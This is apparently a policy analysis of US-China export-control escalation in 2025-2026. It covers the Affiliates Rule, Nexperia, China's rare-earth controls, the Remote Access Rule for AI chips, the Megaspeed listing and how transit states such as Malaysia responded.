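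Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied to a listed company and any branch that was legally part of it, but not to legally separate subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them too. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025) describes how listed companies could set up new foreign companies and buy through them, so BIS had to keep publishing rules to add each one by name.

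The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September, replaced this with an ownership test. If one or more listed companies together own at least 50% of a firm, directly or indirectly, the firm automatically comes under the same restrictions. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%, so C is covered. If the two owners face different restrictions, C gets the stricter set.

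The test also applies at each link in a chain of ownership. If A and B together own half of C, and C owns half of Company D, then D is covered too, even though A and B's effective stake in D is only 25%. If D owned half of another firm, that firm would also be covered, with an effective stake of only 12.5%.

BIS took the test from the Treasury, which has long applied it to financial sanctions. BIS made exporters responsible for finding out who owns their customers and liable for mistakes, even those made in good faith. An exporter who is unsure of the ownership must resolve the doubt, get a licence or find an exception that applies. A large stake below 50% counts only as a warning sign.

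The rule applied to affiliates in every foreign country. A listed Chinese company's subsidiary in Penang would need a licence for American goods that it had bought without one the week before. The change was small for advanced AI chips, because BIS had required a licence for any buyer with a Chinese parent since 2023. The new burden fell on ordinary American products, such as software, instruments and cheap chips. The ownership test would also miss many of the dealers in the smuggling cases, because a trading company owned outright by a Malaysian businessman, for example, is not half-owned by a listed firm.

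Many of the firms the rule covered were subsidiaries inside China, where no transit state was involved, so it is a mixed case. BIS had good reason to call it a measure against evasion, since a listed company could otherwise escape the restrictions by registering a new subsidiary. But for the subsidiaries, including those that had never helped anyone evade restrictions, it was a new control.

The size of the rule is hard to judge because the American government publishes no official count of the affiliates it covers, according to The Deep Dive's *Beijing Answers US Rule With Rare Earth Export Controls*. BIS expected about 245 more licence applications a year, while MOFCOM said that the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. These figures are compatible, since most of the subsidiaries presumably bought little from America, and others would not have bothered to apply for a licence that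 BIS usually refuses. The BIS estimate is therefore a poor guide to how Beijing saw the rule.

The rule fits step 2 of the response scale better than step 3, because it covered firms only through their ties to named ones and did not apply to unrelated Chinese buyers. But it affected thousands of firms, which made it about as broad as a step 2 measure can be.

### The Netherlands and Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, was the best-known firm that the Affiliates Rule would cover. It makes simple, cheap chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Its owner was Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had added to the Entity List in the December 2024 package. Nexperia could still buy American goods under the old standard, but the new rule treated it as a restricted Chinese company despite its Dutch headquarters and its factories in Germany and Britain.

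The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to give himself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions. A court in Amsterdam then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Most of Nexperia's chips go to a plant in southern China for packaging, so within weeks carmakers in Europe and Japan warned of stoppages.

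MOFCOM and the Dutch government disagree about how far Washington caused the Dutch intervention. Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025) reproduces MOFCOM's account, which cites documents that the Dutch court released on 14 October. MOFCOM said they showed that American officials had urged the Netherlands to replace the chief executive and adjust the company's governance so that the company could avoid the rule. The Dutch government said it had acted without American pressure, because it feared Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe. The court had also found signs of a conflict of interest over orders to a Chinese factory that Zhang controlled. Both accounts may be partly right, since the Dutch had doubts about Zhang and the threat of American restrictions gave them a strong reason to act quickly.

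The Dutch intervention comes close to step 4, seizure of property, because Wingtech lost control of its company but kept its claim to the profits. China's export ban applied to one firm, so it belongs at step 2. The ban did much more damage than its ranking suggests, because carmakers cannot finish a modern car without these chips.

As with Canada after the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, China retaliated against a third country over a dispute that it blamed on the United States. MOFCOM called the United States the originator of the practice and urged the Dutch to act independently. This time Beijing applied pressure through a company and detained nobody. The White House announced on 1 November that China would let shipments resume, and the Dutch minister suspended his order later that month.

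### Six notices on 9 October

American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September, and Trump and Xi Jinping spoke by phone on 19 September. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on technology policy, lists what followed, and MOFCOM gave its own account on 12 October in its *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*. The main steps are below.

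| Date (2025) | Action | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | BIS lists 32 organisations, 23 of them in China | 2 |
| 29 September | The Affiliates Rule takes effect | 2 |
| 29 September | MOFCOM condemns it within about an hour | 1 |
| 3 October | Washington sets out fees on Chinese ships in American ports, due on 14 October | 3 |
| 4 October | China stops exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations | 2 |
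| 9 October | China announces controls on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | 3 |
| 9 October | The US Treasury imposes sanctions on about 100 people, firms and ships over Iranian oil | 2 |
| 10 October | China announces fees on American ships and an antitrust investigation into Qualcomm | 3 and 2 |
| 10 October | Trump threatens a 100% tariff and controls on critical software | 3, if carried out |

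Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines the great majority of the world's supply. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. On 9 October it published six notices that extended the controls to five more elements, the equipment and technology for processing rare earths, and certain lithium batteries and synthetic diamonds. It also put 14 foreign organisations on its unreliable entity list, which bars them from trade with China. One was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that had taken apart Huawei's chips and shown where the components came from.

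The most ambitious measure, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), covered goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, parts containing them, and the metal targets that chipmakers use to deposit thin films, if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the item's value. For example, a German company would have to ask Beijing before shipping a $1,000 motor part to France if the part contained one dollar's worth of these rare earths. A foreign company would also need a permit if the factory had used Chinese rare-earth technology.

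China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users, organisations on its control lists, and any subsidiary at least 50% owned by a listed organisation. It would decide case by case on applications involving chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory with at least 256 layers, and AI research with potential military uses. Each seller would have to give the next buyer a declaration. Machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain many magnets, and Geopolitechs relays a report that ASML was preparing for trouble and lobbying its allies.

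China's design closely follows the American one. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes a threshold for foreign content and a test resembling the foreign direct product rule. MOFCOM defended itself by noting that the lowest American threshold is 0%, which is true of some chip rules.

Whether China escalated depends on which U.S. measure its response is compared with. The response was at step 3, which was an escalation from the Affiliates Rule at step 2 but only matched the port fees, which were already at step 3. The scale is a poor measure of the scope of Notice 61, which affected manufacturers in dozens of countries that had done nothing to China.

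### From the tariff threat to Busan

Trump's threatened tariff was due to take effect on 1 November, on top of existing duties. Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025) reports that two days after the threat, MOFCOM accused Washington of "typical double standards" and vowed to retaliate if necessary. By 13 October, however, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying "We have substantially de-escalated" and expected the two presidents to meet in South Korea as planned, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster.

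Neither side had yet carried out its main threat. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters on 15 October that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the Chinese measures a "global supply-chain power grab". In the same press conference he said he expected both governments to return to their positions of a week earlier. Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025) reports that Bessent offered a longer pause in tariffs if China halted its plan. MOFCOM replied the next day that it would keep the controls but approve legitimate civilian applications.

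Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025), the United States agreed to delay the Affiliates Rule for a year, while China postponed its latest rare-earth controls. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), each side would also suspend its port measures, and Washington would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. China would suspend the retaliation it had adopted since March, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028. TVB's *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) adds that the 100% tariff would not go ahead.

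The two governments described the mineral terms differently. The White House said China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls" in place since 2023. China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) reported that Beijing had not confirmed this and that the April 2025 controls remained in force. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, later told VOA that China had suspended its restrictions on the United States without dismantling its control system.

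The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) also made the US suspension temporary. It removed the Affiliates Rule from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and scheduled its return exactly a year later unless BIS acted again. China has since extended its postponement of Notice 61 into January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths*.

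In November 2025, China also suspended the mineral ban of December 2024, except for the prohibition on sales to the American military. It did so as part of a much larger bargain, even though the American chip package that had prompted the ban stayed in force. By contrast, China later gave way in the dispute over the two Lithuanian banks only after the EU had done so.

### Did the Affiliates Rule cause the rare-earth controls?

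Hu Xijin, a nationalist Chinese commentator quoted by Geopolitechs, traced the whole round of tension to the rule of 29 September, which he called American leverage for the next talks. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the trade law scholar Cui Fan (2025), also begins with that rule and goes straight from it to the notices of 9 October.

China acted on 9 October, practically its first opportunity after promising "necessary measures" in reply to the rule. Government offices had closed on 1 October for the National Day holiday, and 9 October was the first working day afterwards.

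Chinese officials must also have prepared the reply earlier, because they would have had only one working day before the holiday to write six notices, technical appendices and a template for exporters' declarations. They had been building the system for at least a year. China's regulations of October 2024 already gave MOFCOM power over foreign-made goods, and Notice 46 had used a simple version of the idea. South Korean media reported that Beijing wrote to Korean manufacturers in April 2025 to stop them from supplying the American military with products containing Chinese rare earths. According to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, MOFCOM's explanation was that foreign firms had been passing controlled rare earths on to military users since then.

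China's advance preparation is the best argument for Bessent's view, but it is also compatible with retaliation. Bessent told CNBC on 15 October that China had intended to act "all along", and rejected the claim that it was responding to American measures. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he and Greer called the Chinese step wildly out of proportion to anything the United States had done. But governments prepare weapons so that they can use them when provoked. Ren Yi, a Chinese blogger with a large following, said almost exactly this. He wrote that a control system takes years to build and that "ideally, you don't use it".

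The United States seems to have had its measure ready too. The docket number of the Affiliates Rule begins with 250509, and BIS docket numbers normally begin with a date, so the agency had probably prepared a version by 9 May 2025, the day before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to negotiate their first truce of the year. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had reportedly told the Commerce Department to hold back new restrictions during the talks, and Bessent had promised after Madrid that there would be none. The newsletter raises the possibility that different parts of the American government failed to coordinate. If so, Beijing may have mistaken the bureaucratic release of an old draft for a deliberate breach of a promise, the kind of misreading that Jervis's spiral model describes.

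Other American steps could also have provoked China. Bessent said that Li Chenggang, China's chief trade negotiator, had threatened in August to "unleash chaos on the global system" if the port fees went ahead. MOFCOM said this distorted the facts. If Bessent was right, China was threatening severe retaliation before the Affiliates Rule came out, which weakens the case that the rule was the sole cause. It also gives little support to his own claim, since a threat to act if the port fees went ahead is a threat to retaliate. But China also answered the port fees with fees of its own, announced on 10 October and due to start on 14 October, the same day as the American ones. The rare-earth controls therefore need some further explanation.

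The Entity List additions are a weaker explanation for China's October notices. BIS makes such additions often, and the largest batch in September came two days before the Madrid talks. The day after those additions, China responded by opening two investigations, one into the dumping of American analogue chips and the other into whether American chip measures discriminated against China. The Treasury's sanctions over Iranian oil came on the same day as the October notices, too late to have caused them.

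Bargaining explains some of the timing that anger does not. The presidents were due to meet at the end of October, and the existing tariff truce would expire on 10 November. Most of the Chinese controls were to start on 8 November, and the part covering foreign-made goods on 1 December. Measures that take effect just after a summit are easy to trade away there, and Washington timed its tariff the same way. But some Chinese measures, including the controls on rare-earth technology, applied at once, and China would hardly have needed a new claim over foreign-made goods just to have something to concede.

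Analysts at Trivium China, in *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025), thought Beijing wanted a pause in all hostile measures while talks continued, beyond the existing tariff pause. This explanation seems the most convincing because it accounts for China's anger at a series of American actions and not just the largest. MOFCOM counted 20 such actions in just over 20 days. Ren Yi similarly described China's retaliation as training, meant to make Washington remember the pain before acting again during negotiations.

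The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the Chinese measures "may have been issued in response" to the Affiliates Rule and the new listings. That wording is too cautious about the timing of the measures but about right for their content. China would probably have claimed authority over foreign-made rare-earth products eventually, but without the Affiliates Rule it probably would not have done so that week or alongside five other notices. The exchange of concessions at Busan adds little evidence, since the deal also covered soybeans and fentanyl.

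Even if the rule was the main trigger, enforcement in third countries may not have been. On 12 October, MOFCOM complained that the rule hit thousands of Chinese companies. Four days later, in answer to a question about Nexperia, it raised the treatment of a subsidiary abroad, but it did not mention the chip routes through Malaysia or Singapore.

### Breadth and retaliation

China retaliated more strongly when an American measure affected more of its companies. It responded to the listing of 23 Chinese organisations with two trade investigations. It responded to the December 2024 package, which restricted much of the chip industry and about 140 named organisations, by banning exports of several minerals. The Affiliates Rule affected thousands of firms in every sector, and China's response affected manufacturers worldwide. Whether BIS called a measure a control or a way of stopping evasion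 seems to have made little difference. This suggests that an enforcement measure naming ten dealers in Kuala Lumpur is unlikely to provoke retaliation like that of October 2025, but one that defines its targets by category might.

However, there are only a few cases, and the broad measures were also the ones that embarrassed Chinese leaders most. One of them came in the middle of talks. A broad rule issued in a calmer year might have provoked less retaliation.

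The breadth of Notice 61 also hurt China. Because the notice applied to everyone, it gave Washington an argument for a joint response with its allies, and the Group of Seven finance ministers had the matter on their agenda within a week. At its 16 October briefing, MOFCOM also had to respond to European companies' fears of halting production while they waited for permits. Washington had run the same risk with the Affiliates Rule, which would have restricted a European company's supplier because of who owned the supplier's shares.

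The outcome could also encourage both governments. China published its notices on 9 October, and three weeks later the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. If a government retaliates when it thinks success is likely enough, Chinese leaders now have a reason to think success is more likely. American officials can instead conclude that their own pressure worked, since China suspended its controls after Trump threatened a 100% tariff.

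## The American licence rule of November 2026 and China's reply

On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted the sale of AI chips to five transit states and the rental of such chips to Chinese companies. Two days later President Trump landed in Shenzhen for a summit with Xi Jinping. The 2025 Affiliates Rule also preceded a summit, by a few weeks, and China replied within ten days with its rare-earth controls. This time MOFCOM threatened countermeasures but had announced none by 1 December, and it extended a concession on minerals eight days after the rule came out.

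### Who needs a licence

The Remote Access Rule took effect on 19 November. Among other things, it requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose these countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries. BIS had planned a similar list in 2007 but left it empty. BIS will decide applications case by case. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it will consider how well the destination country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with BIS, so a transit government can improve its data centres' chances of getting chips by cooperating.

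Buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, need no licence. The seller must instead report each sale to BIS by the start of the following month, giving the parties, the product, the quantity and any further users. An American cloud company can therefore buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

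A separate requirement applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia. WilmerHale points out that American data-centre operators are not exempt. The American company in Malaysia can import its chips freely but needs a licence before it rents a large block of them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

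BIS has tried to prevent obvious evasions. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a Singaporean company renting chips to train a model for a Chinese company would count as a Chinese user. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips needs a licence for the change.

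The rule makes an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content. This could matter a good deal to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, whose video and shopping services depend on such systems. But Katten warns that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to give operators of these systems only 90 days before they too need a licence.

### How many chips the threshold allows

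TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each perform roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800, so 12 million TPP equals about 760 of these chips. The Vanguard USA reports a similar count, about 750, citing the technology news site TechCrunch.

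Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The think tank IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, which would have 1.7 times the H200s' combined processing performance. One B200 is therefore worth about 2.3 H200s (1.7 divided by 0.75), or roughly 36,000 units, so about 335 B200s would reach the threshold. They would fill 42 servers at eight to a server. If each server cost $400,000, like those that Malaysian customs seized in October, the total would be about $17 million.

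The threshold is small by the industry's standards. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was nearly 900 times as large. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and says the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted small orders more than twice that size from licensing. A Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred chips abroad without BIS's approval, but a company would need approval to rent enough to train a leading model.

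BIS counts chips in linked data centres together. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two sites. It needs a licence if the sites share work, because their total is 12.6 million units, but not if they operate separately with 6.3 million each. Law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether a provider must also add its Chinese customers together. WilmerHale describes a total for all the companies that the rule covers, while Katten advises data centres to track each customer group against the threshold. A provider with ten unrelated Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would need a licence only if it must add them together.

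### The February deadline and the threat to governments

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the legal prohibition that such a licence would lift. An operator that needs no more American hardware might therefore keep serving these customers without a licence and risk being blacklisted, but that risk would probably deter an operator that plans to grow.

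The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure foreign capacity just before the rule came out. The deadline limits what they gained by hurrying, because earlier contracts also need a licence.

BIS also warned the governments of transit states that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export-control system, and penalties on the people and firms involved. An import restriction would be a secondary measure at step 3 of the response scale, and it could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with chips. So far BIS has only threatened these measures, although the rule's licence requirement is already at step 3.

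### Old loophole or new control

BIS describes the remote-access requirement as "a logical extension of existing controls", which is partly fair. According to WilmerHale, BIS says a licence was already required if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it encourages operators that lacked one to report themselves. For those operators, the rule enforces an older requirement, if BIS is right about what that requirement covered. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre arrangements contestable.

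The restriction is new for most other operators. BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers to cloud computing, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

The same document also restricts China's own chip designers. Foreign factories will find it harder to make advanced chips for designers from China or the five transit states unless BIS has approved the designers. If China retaliates, it may be responding to the limits on renting and chip design or to the licences for Southeast Asia, and only the licences are purely a measure against third countries. The Remote Access Rule therefore isolates the effect of enforcement no better than the Affiliates Rule did.

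### The Supermicro prosecution and the May guidance

Earlier in 2026 Washington took two narrower steps that better test whether enforcement provokes escalation. In March, prosecutors charged the Supermicro employees whose case Epoch AI used in its smuggling estimate. If the charges are accurate, this was one of the largest documented diversions of AI chips, but China took no countermeasure that it linked to the case. The defendants worked for an American company, so Beijing had no national champion to defend, whereas it had Huawei to defend when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou.

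The guidance of 31 May directly affected Chinese companies by reaffirming the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* reports that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. The guidance thus covered many buyers but took nothing away from them, except perhaps from those who had hoped the requirement had lapsed. China imposed countermeasures three weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the guidance prompted them.

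### What China retaliated against in 2026

The June countermeasures had a different cause. People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. listing certain Chinese firms as "military companies"* (2026) reports that on 13 June MOFCOM protested against the Pentagon adding Chinese firms to its list of "military companies". On 22 June China put ten American firms and organisations on its export-control list and barred its government from buying the products of 46 American companies. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026) quotes MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong as saying that the Pentagon's list had made a response necessary. Both sides acted at step 2.

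On 5 August China announced a larger package of measures. It tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. It stopped American certification bodies from doing follow-up factory inspections for their Chinese counterparts, and it put American testing companies and six other American entities on its countermeasures list. According to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), MOFCOM said it was responding to actions by the American telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the Department of Homeland Security.

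China's choice of targets supports that explanation. The FCC approves electronic equipment for the American market and decides which laboratories may test it, and China acted against American testers and certifiers. The FCC had also stopped approving new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The Homeland Security measures were probably additions to the department's list of firms it accuses of using forced labour in Xinjiang. When the department added three more Chinese entities in October, MOFCOM said it had already taken "resolute countermeasures" against earlier additions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. blacklisting of Chinese firms* (2026).

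None of this concerned AI chips or transit states. The drone controls were at step 3, but the FCC's drone restriction was also a broad trade measure, so China matched it. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) quotes MOFCOM calling the package "overall restrained" and warning of further countermeasures if Washington added restrictions. In 2026, unlike in December 2024, MOFCOM has usually named the American measure it was answering, so its silence about other measures is more informative.

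| American measure in 2026 | Who bears it | China's response by 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro prosecution, March | A few defendants | No countermeasure that China linked to it |
| Guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, 31 May | Chinese-owned buyers abroad | No countermeasure that China linked to it |
| Pentagon's "military companies" list, June | Named Chinese firms | Protest, then action against named firms |
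| FCC and Homeland Security measures, up to August | Named Chinese firms and classes of equipment | Action against named firms and a broad trade measure |
| Remote Access Rule, 16 November | Chinese users everywhere and most chip buyers in five countries | Protest and a threat of countermeasures |
| Megaspeed listing, 23 November | Seven firms in Southeast Asia | No countermeasure that China linked to it |

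### Megaspeed and the cost of waiting

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible diversion to China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official account of what followed. The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

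BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. By then, senators and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion when it listed Megaspeed and six other companies, but did not claim that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

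One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed source who said that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, called the listing a mistake and promised to challenge it by every legal means. The public objection came from Alibaba, although MOFCOM has often protested when Washington lists Chinese companies.

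Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If he was right, American officials' fear of escalation delayed action against a company in a transit state for more than a year. It may have delayed action against others too. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and that Washington had held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The 2026 record therefore has the selection problem that sanctions researchers worry about. China had few chances to retaliate against provocative listings because Washington made hardly any.

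The Megaspeed listing is still useful evidence because Washington did not fully control its timing. Press reports about Nvidia's links with the company made the matter public that month, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for eleven days. Even so, BIS waited until after Trump's summit with Xi to list the company.

### From the threat to the mineral extension

China responded to the Remote Access Rule within a day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against people abroad. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry objected to American interference in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The commerce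 ministry had not mentioned chip routes through Southeast Asia a year earlier, so China now treats American pressure there as a grievance of its own.

MOFCOM said that China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[ed] on going its own way", but did not say whether that meant keeping the rule, refusing licences under it or adding more restrictions.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the talks mentioned AI chips. The two governments agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship. Trump also described a "30-for-30" deal in which each country would cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, but a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV says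 the first official accounts gave no starting date.

Most of the truce had been renewed before the rule came out, so the renewals cannot show how Beijing reacted to it. The two governments had already extended the tariff truce of 2025 to 10 January 2027. On 5 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which extended the Affiliates Rule's suspension to the same date.

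China's suspension of its December 2024 mineral ban was due to end on 27 November. On 24 November, the day after the Megaspeed listing, MOFCOM extended it to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). MOFCOM could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. The extension was for only two months, though, whereas the original suspension lasted a year. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that the new end date roughly matches that of the rest of the truce, so China can reconsider everything together in January.

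On 1 December MOFCOM raised the subject again while rejecting an American warning about the risks of doing business in China. According to Global Times, it complained about the Remote Access Rule, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, and proposed rules that would widen American limits on investment in China. MOFCOM mentioned neither Supermicro nor Megaspeed, though it complained generally about sanctions lists. It urged Washington to stop but, in that report, did not repeat its threat of countermeasures.

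### Tolerated, postponed or hidden

China seems to have tolerated narrower enforcement. The truce cannot fully explain why it let the Supermicro case and the May guidance pass, because it retaliated twice in the summer of 2026 while the truce was in force. More likely, neither measure hurt Chinese companies enough, and Beijing had little wish to defend alleged smugglers. China may also tolerate the Megaspeed listing, but a week is too short to be sure, and Alibaba is important enough that Beijing could take up its complaint later.

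The Remote Access Rule is harder to interpret. China took countermeasures over the Pentagon's list nine days after protesting, and at that pace it would have responded to the rule by 26 November. But China's August package was a response to measures that the FCC had been adding since the autumn of 2025, so China sometimes waits months. It also has reasons to wait here, because BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January and may still change it. Chinese companies can keep using their existing foreign capacity until 17 February, and they will not know how much they have lost until BIS has decided some applications. If BIS approves most of them, MOFCOM will have little to retaliate against.

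The truce gave Beijing a further reason for restraint. In the earlier invented example, the target lost 5 units when a transit route closed and would lose 3 by retaliating. If retaliation also ended a truce worth 4 units, the target would lose 7, more than the 5 it could regain even if retaliation were certain to succeed. Chinese leaders had much at stake in November, including lower tariffs and a possible further meeting with Trump in Miami in December. Trump also defended sales of less advanced chips to China and suggested that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls.

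However, this calculation applies mainly to a large response such as new rare-earth controls. China could have blacklisted a few American cloud companies, as it had other American firms in June, without much risk to the truce. It had not done so by 1 December, so either it did not mind the rule as much as MOFCOM claimed or it was saving its response for later.

The contrast with October 2025 also needs explaining, since both American rules were broad and came out during a truce. The Affiliates Rule affected thousands of Chinese companies in every sector, while the Remote Access Rule mostly affects the few that rent hundreds of advanced chips abroad. This time Beijing could also see that the rule came out of a quarrel inside the American government. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. James Chen, a professor of diplomacy at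 Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA that the dispute looked more like an internal power struggle than a broader confrontation with China. In Jervis's terms, Beijing had less reason to mistake the rule for a deliberate betrayal by Trump.

China therefore seems more likely to be postponing its response to the Remote Access Rule than tolerating the rule, probably mainly because of the truce. Chen thought Beijing had prepared for the worst but would rather keep a low profile unless it had to respond. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat after the new Congress meets in January, with China falling back on rare-earth restrictions.

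If he is right, the cause of that retaliation may be very hard to identify. Unless the governments act, the tariff truce, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and China's pause on its rare-earth controls will all end on 10 January. Democrats will control both houses of Congress, where the MATCH Act, a bill, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that this was likely to be "a pretty big red line". Chinese mineral controls in late January could be a reply to any of these. The Remote Access Rule would be a more convincing cause if China acted against American cloud providers soon after BIS refused a large licence application, and cited the refusal as its reason.

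## How transit governments respond to American pressure

The effect of enforcement is easier to isolate in the replies of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to the Remote Access Rule than in China's. In the first three weeks, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand promised to act against diversion and asked Washington to discuss the terms. Malaysia also named some demands it would refuse.

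### Malaysia's permits and their gaps

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for exporting high-performance American AI chips or sending them through the country. It announced the requirement ten days after press reports that Washington was drafting limits on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and the prospect of country-wide limits probably led it to act sooner. The Emirates' export-control law of 2007 had a similar origin.

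Customs officers have since made two large seizures in the free trade zone of the country's main airport, taking 72 servers with advanced AI chips in June 2026 and 30 more on 15 October. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the October consignment was travelling between two Asian countries and its papers described the servers as electric components. Officials link both shipments to a syndicate they blame for five smuggling attempts.

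At the October price of about $400,000 each, the 102 servers were worth about $41 million. Epoch AI found about $1.6 billion a year in unexplained server trade between Malaysia and China. If all of that trade was diversion and it has continued at the same rate, the two seizures stopped less than 3% of a year's flow.

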